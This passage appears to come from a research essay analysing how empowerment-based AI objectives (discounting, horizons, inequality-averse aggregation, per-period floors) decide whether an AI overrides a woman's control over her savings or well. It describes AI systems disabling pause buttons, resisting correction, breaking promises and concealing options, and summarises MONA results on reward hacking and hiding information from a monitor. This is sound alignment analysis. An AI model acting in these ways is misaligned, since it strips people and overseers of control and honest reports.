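| View | Investment case | Danger case, if she refuses | Consent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discounted sum | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict, and make cancelling hard |
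| Mill, Arneson | Leave her alone | Warn her, then leave her alone | Allow |
| Dworkin | Ask her instead | Perhaps restrict, with strong proof and no milder method | Allow |
| Rawls | Leave her alone | Restrict only if her reason has evidently failed | Allow |
| Nozick | Leave her alone | Leave her alone, unless catastrophe changes the rule | Allow, even if she can't cancel |
| Berlin | Probably leave her alone | Weigh the loss openly | Allow |
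| Goertzel | His argument gives no support | Restrict, if the danger threatens humanity | Doesn't depend on consent |

The philosophers agree most about the investment case. Dworkin's principle of a wider range of freedom comes closest to permitting it, but the woman is not about to do anything irreversible, and the AI could take the milder step of offering her the investment. If she accepts, it becomes the consent case.

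Those two cases have the same power path, but all the philosophers treat them differently. Any formula that scores only the path must score them equally, so no discount factor or aggregation rule can block one and allow the other. The AI would also have to consider whether she asked, for instance through a right of veto.

The consent case becomes controversial once the woman gives up her right to cancel. Nozick thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he would presumably enforce a five-year lock. Mill would refuse to enforce a slavery contract, and his doubts about irrevocable decisions count against long locks too. Dworkin would probably enforce the lock against a temptation she had named in advance, as Odysseus's crew did for him.

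The sharpest disagreement is over the danger case. Mill and Arneson would let her lose the farm, since the choice is hers and she has understood it. Dworkin might not, because the loss is permanent and would leave her with no choices to make. It isn't clear that either view is wrong, because respecting her decision would mean giving up all the decisions she could still have made.

But the gap narrows if other people depend on the same well. Mill's principle allows society to prevent harm to others, so he could support rationing for the whole village, and Rawls could too if it applied to everyone equally. Goertzel's argument is about shared dangers like this one. His critics can accept that some restriction is legitimate and still object to how long it lasts, to people having no right to stop it, and to having an AI enforce it.

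## Does counting the future less, or looking less far ahead, prevent it?

A patient AI trades present human control for later human empowerment because the long future outweighs the present. An obvious remedy is to make it less patient by lowering gamma or shortening the horizon, either of which changes only one number in the objective. The thresholds below are again calculated from the invented cases, using plain sums of bits.

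### Lowering the discount factor

In the investment case, the woman loses 2 bits for five years and then gains 1 bit for ever. By the break-even condition, the AI makes this trade when gamma^5 is more than two thirds, which means that gamma is above about 0.922. In the danger case, she also loses 2 bits for five years, and she gains 3 bits from the twenty-first year on, when the well would have run dry. The AI rations the water when:

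*gamma^20 × 3 > (1 − gamma^5) × 2*

This holds when gamma is above about 0.926. So a designer who lowers gamma far enough to protect the woman's savings also stops the AI from saving her farm. Between the two thresholds, the AI takes the savings and lets the well run dry, which is the reverse of what most people would want. The consent case has the same threshold as the investment case, so at a gamma of 0.92 the AI would also refuse to lock up savings for a woman who had asked it to.

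The thresholds are this close only because of the numbers chosen for the cases. If the well had 10 years left instead of 20, the AI would ration the water at any gamma above about 0.887, and a gamma of 0.9 would give the right answer in both cases. If it had 40 years left, gamma would have to be above about 0.953 for the AI to ration the water. But the designer has to choose gamma before knowing which dangers the AI will meet, and when.

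Small changes to a trade can also lead the AI to accept it despite a low gamma. At 0.92, the AI needs a permanent gain of about 1.03 bits to make up for the five years of restriction, so it would take the savings if it expected the woman to end up with 4.1 bits instead of 4. It might also accept part of the trade. If each year of restriction adds 0.2 bits to what she will have afterwards, the AI would refuse the full five-year plan but hold her savings for two years, releasing them when she could have 3.4 bits. Each year of waiting is worth 2.3 bits to the AI, while the wait deprives her of 2 bits in the first year, 2.2 in the second and 2.4 in the third.

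Discounting does make the AI less overprotective. At gamma = 0.99, it would stop a woman from climbing if her chance of dying was above about 1 in 300, and at 0.92 the limit rises to about 1 in 35. It would disable the off switch if her chance of using it was above about 1 per cent a year at 0.99, or about 9 per cent at 0.92.

However, an AI that discounts the future this heavily gives almost no weight to distant harm. Suppose the woman will lose all 3 bits for ever, starting in 50 years. At gamma = 0.99, the AI counts this as a loss of about 180 bits. At 0.92, it counts the loss as about 0.6 bits, so it would not restrict her by even 1 bit for one year to prevent it. If the loss starts in 100 years, the AI counts it as less than a hundredth of a bit at 0.92.

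The AI may still act once a danger comes closer. At gamma = 0.92, it would begin rationing when the well had 17 years left, if five years of rationing could still save the well at that point. Discounting would then delay the rescue by only three years. But some dangers, such as a slow poisoning of the groundwater, are easy to prevent early and can't be prevented later.

The effect of gamma also depends on the length of a period. A gamma of 0.99 per year lets the AI make both trades, but 0.99 per month is about 0.89 per year, which blocks both. Heitzig and Potham require that if two paths contain the same amounts of power in a different order, their AI must prefer the one with more power earlier. This keeps gamma below 1, but a gamma of 0.9999 meets the requirement too.

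### Stopping at a horizon

With a horizon of H years and no discounting, the woman in the investment case has 3H bits if the AI leaves her alone and 5 + 4 × (H − 5) if it restricts her. Restricting her scores higher when H is at least 16. In the danger case, she has 60 bits if left alone, once H is 20 or more, and 3H − 10 if restricted, so the AI rations the water when H is at least 24. With a horizon of 16 to 23 years, the AI restricts her to increase her later power but does not act against the danger.

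The table shows how both limits change with the length of the restriction. The woman again has 1 bit during the restriction and 4 bits for ever afterwards, instead of a constant 3.

| Length of the restriction | The AI restricts her if gamma is above | Or if its horizon is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.67 | 4 years |
| 2 years | 0.82 | 7 years |
| 5 years | 0.92 | 16 years |
| 10 years | 0.96 | 31 years |
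| 20 years | 0.98 | 61 years |

So a horizon blocks long restrictions and allows short ones, whatever their purpose. Whether the AI protects her from a danger also depends on when the danger would arrive. With a horizon of 16 years, it rations the water if the well has 10 years left and does nothing if it has 20, although in either case she would permanently lose everything when the well ran dry. It would also accept an investment that gave her 4 bits until the sixteenth year and nothing afterwards, since this scores the same as 4 bits for ever.

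An AI in continuous use would probably have a rolling horizon, so each year it would again look H years ahead. Dangers that were at first beyond the horizon would come within it as time passes. With H at 16, the AI starts rationing when the well has 12 years left, if that is still early enough.

A rolling horizon can also make the AI break its promises. Suppose again that each year of waiting adds a tenth of a bit to what the woman will have when the AI releases her savings. With a horizon of 30 years, the AI's best plan is to hold the savings for 5 years, and it can honestly tell her so. But after 5 years it looks 30 years ahead again, and holding the savings a little longer now scores higher than releasing them. It releases them only after 9 years, even though its forecasts were right. This is a milder form of the endless postponement described earlier. A constant gamma does not cause it,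 because an AI that discounts at a constant rate ranks the remaining plans the same from one year to the next.

Heitzig and Potham exclude fixed planning horizons with an axiom they call prefix independence. An AI that prefers one path to another must still prefer it when the same extra period is added to the start of both. A fixed horizon violates this because the added period moves the last period beyond the horizon.

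The designer could instead set a fixed end date, say 10 years from now. The AI then sticks to its plan, but it has no reason to leave the woman anything after that date. The usual repair is to add a value for what she holds at the end, for instance her bits in the final year multiplied by some number K. In the investment case, the AI then compares 30 + 3K with 25 + 4K, so it takes the savings whenever K is more than 5. In the danger case, it compares 30 + 3K with 20 + 3K. The well is still full enough after 10 years to give her 3 bits on either path, so the AI never rations the water, however large K is. The repair brings back the trade that the horizon was meant to block, and the AI still ignores the danger. To include the danger, the AI would have to value the water left in the well by forecasting the years after the end date, which would make its horizon long again.

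### Caring only about the present

In the extreme case, the AI counts only the current period. Heitzig and Potham call such a robot "perfectly impatient". Even this robot may take the woman's savings if her goals aren't tied to particular dates, because the sixteen later outcomes then count towards her present power. It would restrict her immediately if her own discount factor, gamma_h, is above about 0.93.

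In an online essay, a researcher who wants corrigibility to be an AI's only aim considered concentrating its concern on the present for a different reason. His formula measured how strongly a person's choices at a given time shape the world according to her values at that time. He first averaged this over all times equally and found two problems:

- If the person's first order had lasting effects, such as turning everything into paperclips, the AI would remain inclined to carry it out after she had changed her mind.
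- The AI might refuse to shut down or to spend resources, because her later selves would lose an obedient servant or might want the resources.

In the second problem, the AI limits what she can do now to increase her own later power, as in an intertemporal power trade. To avoid both problems, the researcher suggested that the AI weight each moment by the probability it assigns to that moment being the present. Once it is sure of the date, it serves only her present wishes. He thought this might be too extreme and also considered spreading the weight over a short window, so that the AI would avoid manipulating her earlier and later selves and might check with her more often.

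A reader objected that on Monday the AI would care only about Monday's orders, so it might alter itself to keep serving them on Tuesday and ignore new ones. Alternatively, the reader said, it might not care about Tuesday at all and plan badly. The researcher replied that a corrigible AI would tell the person about this flaw. By his formula, it would alter itself only if the person's orders conveyed a wish for it to do so. He conceded that an order could convey this by accident, if nearly everyone who might give that order cared about nothing else. The reader also doubted that anyone could easily train a competitive AI with only short-term aims.

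The researcher has since withdrawn the formula, because an AI that followed it would have an incentive to ruin the world by most people's standards. The error was in how the formula measured power. Concentrating on the present might still work with a better measure, but nobody seems to have tested this.

An AI that cares only about today has no reason of its own to keep tomorrow's version open to correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) deals with this by adding a rule. In its basic method, the AI makes short-sighted predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent a correction without giving anything up, and it receives that predicted reward when it accepts the correction, so it gains nothing by resisting. A modified version also stops the AI from deliberately changing its own goals and extends the method to any new AI it creates. The method worked in two small simulated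 worlds.

### Spending people's later options

An AI that gives the future little weight can also make the opposite trade, using up people's later options to give them more now. Suppose it could pump the woman's well harder, so that she had 4 bits instead of 3 for 20 years and then none for ever. At gamma = 0.99, pumping harder scores about 73 and leaving the well alone scores 300, so the AI leaves it alone. At 0.92, pumping harder scores about 40.6 and leaving the well alone scores 37.5, so the AI pumps it dry. The same discounting that protects the woman's savings would make the AI cause the disaster in the danger case. An AI with a horizon of 15 years, the longest that blocks the investment case, would pump the well dry even if the water lasted only 12 years.

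Trades like this are hard to notice because the woman would have more power for years, and she would probably approve of the AI until the water ran out.

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be cautious about giving a person the means to harm herself. That caution also depends on the AI giving weight to her future power. An AI that gave the future no weight would weigh the extra options those means give her only against any loss that already appears in her present power.

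### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted approver

Designers could keep the AI short-sighted and leave the long view to people. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole task. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only the reward for its current step, but this reward includes someone's judgement of how useful the step will be later:

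- Ordinary training: *reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps*
- MONA: *reward for this step + approval of this step*

MONA targets plans that take several steps and earn a high reward in a way the designers would reject. Even if the approver cannot recognise such a plan, a step that only sets up a later trick earns the AI nothing extra unless the approver sees some use in it.

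Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that its own program could easily pass. With MONA, it received less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, stricter tests.

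In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made each decision from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal the nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

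The remaining setting is the most relevant to horizons. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects this. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with a box and then scoring twice. The further ahead the agent looked, the more likely it was to block the camera. When it looked only a short way ahead and the approval was unreliable, it often failed to do the task at all. At a range of horizons in between, it behaved as intended. In this setting, then, a shorter horizon prevented a harmful plan, provided that the approval made up for the lost foresight.

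This pattern doesn't always hold. Farquhar and colleagues also built a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. None of the experiments measured anyone's power, and the two with language models lasted only two steps.

They also prove that an ordinary agent choosing a step has an incentive to influence every later state of the world and every later reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval. In the investment case, this means the AI wouldn't take the woman's savings this year to give her more in the sixth year unless the approver rewarded it for doing so.

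The approver therefore decides whether to make the trade. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected value of everything that follows under the best plan, the short-sighted AI behaves exactly like an ideal far-sighted one. An approver who added up the woman's power at gamma = 0.99 would approve of taking her savings, and the AI would take them.

A human approver can make distinctions that no setting of gamma or H can. She can reject the investment case because nobody asked the woman, allow the consent case because the woman did ask, and check the water level before deciding about the well. But this works only if she judges each step herself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an approver might instead rely on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, which could favour a harmful step without explaining the expected benefit. If the approver asked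 a forecasting AI whether the woman would be freer in the end, she would be acting on the same calculation that MONA was meant to keep out.

The approval also mustn't depend on what happens after the step. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approver's judgement with the results that a fixed copy of the model obtained from each summary, and the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality. This makes promises of later power hard to judge, because people learn which promises to trust by seeing which ones come true. Approvers could perhaps study how earlier restrictions by other people or institutions turned out. But if they rewarded the AI for its own results, it would again have a reason to plan for those results.

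The larger a step is, the more the approver must judge at once. MONA gives no protection against harm done within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the approver can evaluate accurately. If the AI locks up the savings for five years in one transaction, the approver has to judge all five years in advance. If the lock needs renewing every year, she can refuse to renew it when the plan looks worse.

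This kind of safety makes the AI somewhat less capable, because it doesn't learn good strategies that people fail to understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found the famous move by the program AlphaGo that baffled expert Go players before they recognised it as brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for much more capable ones. The same limit would apply to an AI that saw a real danger before anyone else could explain it, so it might not get approval to ration the water in time.

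The method does not specify who the approver should be. If the woman approves each year of the restriction, the investment case becomes much like the consent case, and she can end it by withholding her approval. If a company or a ministry approves on her behalf, the AI no longer makes the trade, but she still loses her savings for five years without being asked. Either way, the AI still has a reason to influence the approval, for instance by making the approver believe that a step will turn out well.

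## Does a more even way of adding up power over time prevent it?

An AI with a long horizon and a gamma close to 1 can still turn down some trades of present control for later power if it gives extra weight to years when a person has little power. In a plain sum, a person's first bit of empowerment in a year counts the same as the twentieth, so a small gain over many comfortable years can make up for a few years with almost none. A rule for adding up power that penalises unevenness gives more weight to the first bits.

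Heitzig and Potham used such a rule in 2025. How much protection a person gets depends almost entirely on the parameter eta, which they set above 1. When they derived the rule from axioms in 2026, they required only that eta be above 0.

### Eight axioms and three formulas

The axioms concern a total, T, that an AI assigns to a power path. In plain words, Heitzig and Potham ask for the following:

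- **T1:** T depends only on the power in each period, in order.
- **T2:** T changes smoothly, and more power in any period raises it.
- **T3:** If two paths have the same power in some period, the level they share there makes no difference to which path is better.
- **T4:** Adding a final period in which everyone has unlimited power leaves T unchanged.
- **T5:** Adding the same period to the start of two paths doesn't change which is better.
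- **T6:** When two successive periods swap places, the order with more power first is better.
- **T7:** Lowering everyone's capabilities by the same factor in all periods doesn't change which path is better. Since power is a logarithm, this takes the same number of bits from every period.
- **T8:** If one person faces two unrelated choices in a single period, T for both together is the sum of T for each.

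The proof combines these with older theorems. T1 to T3 mean that the AI can rank paths by adding up one term for each period. T5 makes each period's term gamma times what it would have been one period earlier, and T6 puts gamma below 1. T7 leaves only terms that are linear or exponential in the number of bits, and T8 determines the logarithm on the outside. The result is Proposition 5, which allows three formulas. In each, k is the number of periods ahead:

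- **Plain sum:** *the sum of gamma^k × P*
- **Peak formula:** *log₂ of the sum of gamma^k × 2^(−eta × P), with eta below 0*
- **Even formula:** *−log₂ of the sum of gamma^k × 2^(−eta × P), with eta above 0*

Suppose a woman can have 2 bits of power in each of two years, or 1 bit in one year and 3 in the other. Without discounting, the plain sum is 4 either way. With the even formula (eta = 1), the number inside the logarithm is 0.5 for the steady path and 0.625 for the uneven one. The AI prefers the smaller number, so it chooses the steady path. With the peak formula (eta = −1), the numbers are 8 and 10, and the AI prefers the larger, so it chooses the uneven path.

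Heitzig and Potham present the even formula as their choice among the three, but their axioms already seem to require it. Under the plain sum or the peak formula, a final period of unlimited power would add an unlimited amount, which breaks T4. The proof uses T4 to require that a period's term shrink to zero as power grows, and only the even formula has such a term. So anyone who accepts all eight axioms must reject the plain sum.

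This rules out less than it seems to, because the axioms don't specify how large eta should be. When eta is close to 0, an AI using the even formula ranks paths almost exactly as it would using the plain sum.

### How much a later gain can repay

The even formula gives each period a penalty of 2^(−eta × P), and the AI aims to minimise the discounted total of these penalties. The calculations from here on apply this formula to invented cases.

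Suppose a woman would have P bits for ever, and the AI takes D bits from her for n periods.

1. If the AI leaves her alone, the total cost is 2^(−eta × P) / (1 − gamma).
2. If it restricts her, each restricted period costs 2^(eta × D) times as much as before. Together these periods cost 2^(eta × D) × 2^(−eta × P) × (1 − gamma^n) / (1 − gamma).
3. More power later can bring the cost of the later periods close to zero, but never below it.

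So if the restricted periods alone cost at least as much as the whole free path, no later gain can make the trade worthwhile. That happens exactly when:

*2^(eta × D) ≥ 1 / (1 − gamma^n)*

With the plain sum, a large enough gain can outweigh any finite loss, but with the even formula, no amount of power the AI promises can outweigh a loss beyond a certain limit. That limit doesn't depend on how much power the woman had to begin with, since P drops out.

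The table shows the largest cut that a later gain can still offset. The first two columns of figures use the eta of 1.1 from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment with a simulated robot, and the first column also uses that experiment's gamma.

| Length of the restriction | eta = 1.1, gamma = 0.99 | eta = 1.1, gamma = 0.999 | eta = 3, gamma = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 6.0 bits | 9.1 bits | 2.2 bits |
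| 5 periods | 4.0 bits | 7.0 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 20 periods | 2.2 bits | 5.1 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 50 periods | 1.2 bits | 4.0 bits | 0.4 bits |

The experiment's values give a woman with 3 bits of power very little protection. The AI would take all her power for five years, leaving her with no choices, if it expected her to have about 3.8 bits afterwards, or about fourteen options instead of eight.

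A more patient AI can also justify deeper cuts. At gamma = 0.999, a designer would need to raise eta from 1.1 to about 1.9 to give a woman the same protection over five years that she has at 0.99. The designer therefore has to set the two parameters together.

### The investment case

The woman in the investment case has 1 bit for five years and then 4, instead of 3 throughout. Write x for 2^eta. Compared with a year at 3 bits, a year at 1 bit costs x² times as much, and a year at 4 bits costs 1/x times as much. The AI restricts her when:

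*(1 − gamma^5) × x² + gamma^5 / x < 1*

For any eta above 0, this simplifies to x² + x < gamma^5 / (1 − gamma^5). At gamma = 0.99 the right-hand side is about 19.4, so the inequality holds only if x is below 3.93, which means eta is below about 1.98. If eta is above that, the AI leaves her savings alone. At gamma = 0.999, the threshold rises to about 3.77.

Between 1.98 and about 2.18, the AI refuses a gain of 1 bit but would accept a larger one. Above that, it refuses any gain, however large. The next table shows this, along with how sure the AI must be that its plan will work when failure would leave the woman at 1 bit forever. Gamma is 0.99.

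| eta | Permanent gain needed after 5 years at 1 bit | Chance of success needed in the investment case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.10 bits | 70% |
| 1 | 0.24 bits | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.43 bits | 96% |
| 2 | 1.07 bits | Refuses even if sure |
| 2.2 | No gain is enough | Refuses even if sure |

The chances of success assume that the AI compares average losses, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does when its uncertainty parameter, rho, is 1. At eta = 1, the loss is 12.5 for leaving her alone, about 8.4 for a successful plan and 50 for a permanent failure. The AI accepts the plan when 8.4p + 50 × (1 − p) is below 12.5, so p, the chance of success, has to be above about 90 per cent. The plain sum requires only 70 per cent. An AI that overrates its plans can still make the mistake, but it has to overrate them by more.

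Even a modest eta greatly shortens the long waits that patient AIs are prone to. At eta = 1, an AI that keeps finding new investments on the same terms stops after ten years, when the woman is due 5 bits, instead of after 90. If her savings grow by a tenth of a bit a year, the AI holds them for about 10 years instead of 79. At gamma = 0.999, it would hold them for about 41 years instead of 979.

Adding up power more evenly also separates the investment case from the danger case better than lowering gamma does. With the plain sum, no gamma protects both the woman's savings and her farm. At eta = 1, the AI takes the savings only if gamma is above about 0.970 and saves the farm if gamma is above about 0.912, so any gamma between those values gets both cases right. At eta = 2, a gamma of 0.99 also gets both right.

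This is an improvement, but the AI would still make many similar trades. It avoids deep cuts much more than shallow ones, so it has reason to choose mild, long restrictions. At eta = 2 and gamma = 0.99, it refuses to hold her at 1 bit for five years so that she can have 4 bits afterwards, but it agrees to hold her at 2 bits for twenty years for the same gain. She would then choose among four things a year instead of eight, without having been asked. Eta would have to be at least 4.35 to ensure that no later gain could justify even a 1-bit cut lasting five years.

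### The same protection between people

Heitzig and Potham protect people from one another in much the same way as they protect one period from another. Corollary 4.1 states their guarantee for a person's last bit in general form. Taking it away can't be made up for by any gains to k other people who also start with 1 bit, as long as:

*k ≤ 2^xi − 1*

Before the change, each of the k + 1 people adds 2^(−xi) to the total of lost power, which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits adds 1 by herself, and the others still add more than zero however powerful they become, so the total is greater than 1.

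The condition for time has the same structure. It can be rewritten as:

*gamma^n / (1 − gamma^n) ≤ 2^(eta × D) − 1*

The left-hand side is the total weight of the later periods relative to the restricted ones, and it replaces k. For a single restricted year at gamma = 0.99, it is 99. So a woman's last bit this year is treated like one person's last bit when ninety-nine others could each gain without limit. With eta at 1, her bit would be safe only if the later years together weighed no more than this one, which requires gamma to be at most 0.5. At gamma = 0.99, eta has to be at least 6.64 to protect it.

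Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to unequal power may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Their guarantee at xi = 1 is strong for two people but weakens as the number of people grows. Protecting someone's last bit of power against the gains of eight billion others would require a xi of about 33.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) asked the corresponding question about money in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*. If two people, Ana and Ben, start with the same income and Ben's could rise without limit, how much could a society justifiably take from Ana to make that possible? Under the family of rules that includes the even formula, the answer is a constant amount. For two people, that amount is 1/xi when expressed in bits of power. This agrees with Corollary 4.1, which puts the limit at exactly one bit when xi = 1.

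Fleurbaey and Zambrano see a serious disadvantage in these rules, because a person who has less than the constant amount can lose everything. The problem is worse over time, because the amount is larger. At the 2025 experiment's values, a woman with fewer than about 6 bits could lose all of them for a year.

They also think that people would choose a higher aversion to inequality if asked Ana's question directly, instead of the usual survey question about how much waste they would accept in a transfer from rich to poor. They cite two surveys of the usual kind, one of students and one of a representative sample in Ontario, which found average coefficients of 2.9 and 3.27. These coefficients apply to amounts of money and eta applies to bits, but someone who counts options instead of bits can convert a coefficient to eta by subtracting 1. The resulting values, about 1.9 and 2.3, lie on either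 side of the 1.98 at which the AI stops taking the woman's savings. The surveys were about different people's incomes, so they are only a rough guide to how people would want their own options spread over their lives.

### One woman among a hundred

With more than one person, eta evens out aggregate power, P, over time, and one person's power can vary widely while P hardly changes. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham gave an example with two people and two periods. On one path, both people have 1 bit of power and then 2. On the other, they take turns, so that one has 1 bit while the other has 2. An AI with eta above 1 prefers that they take turns. But each person has one period at 1 bit and one at 2 on either path, so neither person's power is any more even over time.

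The effect is much stronger in a larger group. Suppose a hundred women have 3 bits each, xi is 1 and eta is 3. If the AI offered the terms of the investment case to all of them at once, it would work out that the trade wasn't worth it and leave them alone. But if it applies the terms to one woman, the group's total of lost power rises by only 3 per cent for five years, then stays 0.5 per cent lower than before for ever. The AI accepts, since:

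*0.049 × 1.03³ + 0.951 × 0.995³ ≈ 0.990*

which is less than 1. It would still accept at eta = 50. Then it can move on to the next woman.

In a large group, each woman's protection comes almost entirely from xi, so xi would need to be above about 1.98 to keep the AI from her savings. Under Heitzig and Potham's alternative order, which first adds up each person's power over their lifetime and then combines the totals, eta applies to each woman's own path. Any eta above 1.98 then protects all of them, whether the AI restricts them together or in turn. This seems a good reason for Heitzig and Potham to reconsider their preference for the other order.

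### When the lean years lie ahead

In the danger case, the woman's leanest years come after the well runs dry. Raising eta therefore makes the AI more willing to restrict her now. The benefit of rationing the water divided by its cost is:

*gamma^20 × (1 − 2^(−3 × eta)) / [(1 − gamma^5) × (2^(−eta) − 2^(−3 × eta))]*

At gamma = 0.99, this ratio is about 39 at eta = 1 and about 135 at eta = 3, compared with 25 for the plain sum. If the well is certain to run dry, the higher ratio is an improvement, at least for people who think the AI should step in.

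However, the AI will also act on much weaker evidence. The next table applies the even formula, again with gamma at 0.99, to the water, the woman's climb and the pause button on an AI whose help is worth 5 bits.

| eta | Rations the water if the chance of a dry well is above | Stops the climb if the chance of death is above | Disables the pause button if the yearly chance of a pause is above |
|---|---|---|---|
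| Plain sum | 4% | 1 in 300 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 1 in 1,400 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1 in 8,300 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1 in 58,000 | 0.02% |

At eta = 3, an AI whose forecasts were accurate would impose five years of rationing on about 134 women whose wells would never run dry to help one woman whose well would run dry. It would forbid a climb that most people would think quite safe. It would also disable the pause button if the woman was likely to use it more often than once in about 4,600 years, because a year without its help is a lean year.

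So a designer who raises eta to stop the AI from taking people's savings also makes it more protective in general and harder to pause. This matters most when the AI's forecasts are pessimistic. If it predicts that the woman in the investment case will eventually lose her savings and be left with nothing, the calculation becomes the same as in a danger case, and a high eta favours taking her savings. Whether the AI restricts her depends heavily on what it predicts will happen if it doesn't, and she may have no way to check that prediction.

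### Judging a life by its worst year

As eta rises without limit, only the worst periods matter. *Maximin* ranks paths by their worst period. *Leximin* does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst periods, then the third-worst, and so on. *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* credits 1975 work by Hammond and by Meyer, and a later book by Lambert, with proving how leximin relates to extreme inequality aversion.

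An AI that uses maximin leaves the woman's savings alone, because her worst year has 3 bits on the free path and 1 on the restricted path. It rations the water to save her farm, because her worst year then has 1 bit instead of 0. Both choices are the same at any level of patience, because maximin uses no discount factor.

But maximin gives very strange answers elsewhere:

- A woman is ill and has only 1 bit. A treatment would leave her unable to choose anything for one year and then give her 4 bits for the rest of her life. The AI refuses to arrange it, even if she asks, because the year of treatment has 0 bits.
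- A healthy woman will have 3 bits in every year except one, in which an illness will leave her with none. The AI could prevent the illness by holding her at 1 bit for the rest of her life, and it does so.
- Another woman will have one year at 1 bit whatever happens. The AI loses nothing by its own measure if it holds her at 1 bit in all the other years as well.

Leximin corrects only the last of these three answers. The even formula behaves almost the same way as leximin when eta is high enough. At gamma = 0.99 and an eta of 6.64 or more, the AI refuses the treatment however much power it would bring. Protecting a person's last bit for a single year requires the same eta, because both results follow from the no-repayment condition, so the AI cannot distinguish the treatment from the theft of a year.

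Asheim and Zuber (2013), in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, examine how these rules work for an endless series of generations. Both maximin and leximin treat generations equally regardless of their order, which conflicts with T6. No rule for an endless series can treat every reordering of the generations as equally good and also count every gain to every generation. Asheim and Zuber therefore ignore gains to any generation that has infinitely many others worse off than itself, arguing that the interests of such generations needn't matter.

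Asheim and Zuber's rule would leave some power unprotected if an AI followed it while managing a town over centuries. Suppose the generations alternate forever between 3 and 4 bits of power. The rule ranks this path exactly as good as one where every generation has 3 bits, because infinitely many generations have less power than each generation with 4. The rule would therefore give the AI no reason to leave those generations their extra bit.

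### The total as a limit

The even formula also makes it harder to pass the test that Heitzig and Potham suggest for an AI doing ordinary work, which is that long-run power must stay at least as high as if today's level continued. The investment case passes this test with the plain sum but fails it with the even formula at gamma = 0.99 once eta is above 1.98. Cuts that meet the no-repayment condition fail the test whatever later gains the AI promises.

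The weakness of the test is that once the AI has lowered the woman's power, the lower level becomes "today's level". At eta = 1, the investment case passes in the first year, because its penalty of 8.4 is less than the 12.5 for staying at 3 bits. A year later, the woman has 1 bit, and the AI compares its next action with staying at 1 bit for ever, which has a penalty of 50. If the AI has been given a new task by then and wants to keep the savings for it, the test no longer stops it. If the AI had correctly predicted its own later behaviour, the plan would have failed the test at the start, but people would have to rely on that prediction.

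### What the path leaves out

A rule that ranks paths by power alone can't take into account who chose them, and T1 makes the even formula such a rule. Suppose the woman in the investment case had asked for a five-year lock she couldn't cancel. With an eta of 1.5 and a gamma of 0.99, the AI accepts both this lock and the restriction nobody asked for. With an eta of 2, it refuses both, so she can't have the lock she wanted.

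A woman who consents to the restriction and can cancel it at once keeps about 3 bits of power while it lasts. She has 3 bits for five years and 4 bits afterwards, so the AI accepts the restriction at any eta. The measure of power already distinguishes her from the woman whose savings the AI took without her consent, so the aggregation rule isn't needed to tell the two cases apart.

However, this measure reflects only whether she is able to leave, not whether she asked for the lock. If the AI locked up her savings without asking but let her undo it with one phone call, her power would follow the same path, and the AI would go ahead. Many pension schemes work this way, enrolling employees unless they opt out, and many people think that is fair. But it is fair only if she knows about the lock and can easily undo it, and an AI that expects her to be better off with the lock has a reason not to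 tell her. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, not telling her would lower her power, since a person who doesn't know that she can cancel is less likely to do so. The AI could accept that loss too if it expected her to gain enough power later.

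## Does a guaranteed minimum in every period prevent it?

Discounting and more even aggregation rules raise the later gain an AI needs before it takes away people's present control, but the AI can still choose milder or longer restrictions. A per-period floor instead sets a minimum level of power that people must have in every period. The AI discards any plan that falls below this minimum, then compares the rest.

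In the investment case, the AI holds a woman at 1 bit for five years so that she can have 4 bits afterwards instead of 3. If the designers never want her to have less than 2 bits, they could penalise the AI for each bit she falls short each year. With plain sums and a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, a penalty of about 17.4 per bit would be enough to stop the trade. But if the AI expected her to end up with 5 bits, the penalty would have to be about 36.8, and a large enough expected gain would outweigh any penalty. If the designers instead require at least 2 bits in every year, the AI leaves her savings alone however much it expects her to gain.

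Under the even formula, some cuts are also too deep for any gain to offset, but how deep they must be depends on gamma and on how long the restriction lasts. A guaranteed minimum stays the same regardless of either. The figures below are again from invented cases and use plain sums and a gamma of 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

### Limits on the total and limits on every year

Safe reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error within safety limits, involves a similar choice. The usual method gives each step a cost and limits the expected total. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) explains why many real tasks also need "state-wise" limits, which every step must satisfy. A self-driving car must avoid collisions at every moment, and a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, because careful handling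 afterwards won't mend a dropped glass.

A limit on total violations lets a system break the rule for a while. In an example from *SCPO* (2023), an agent may incur a total cost of five over ten steps. It reaches that limit at the fifth step and must then switch to the harmless action. Similarly, an AI allowed five restricted years in total could take the woman's savings for five years.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety limit. The table adapts three of them to a minimum of 2 bits and adds a limit on average power for comparison.

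| The limit | Does the investment case pass? | What else passes |
|---|---|---|
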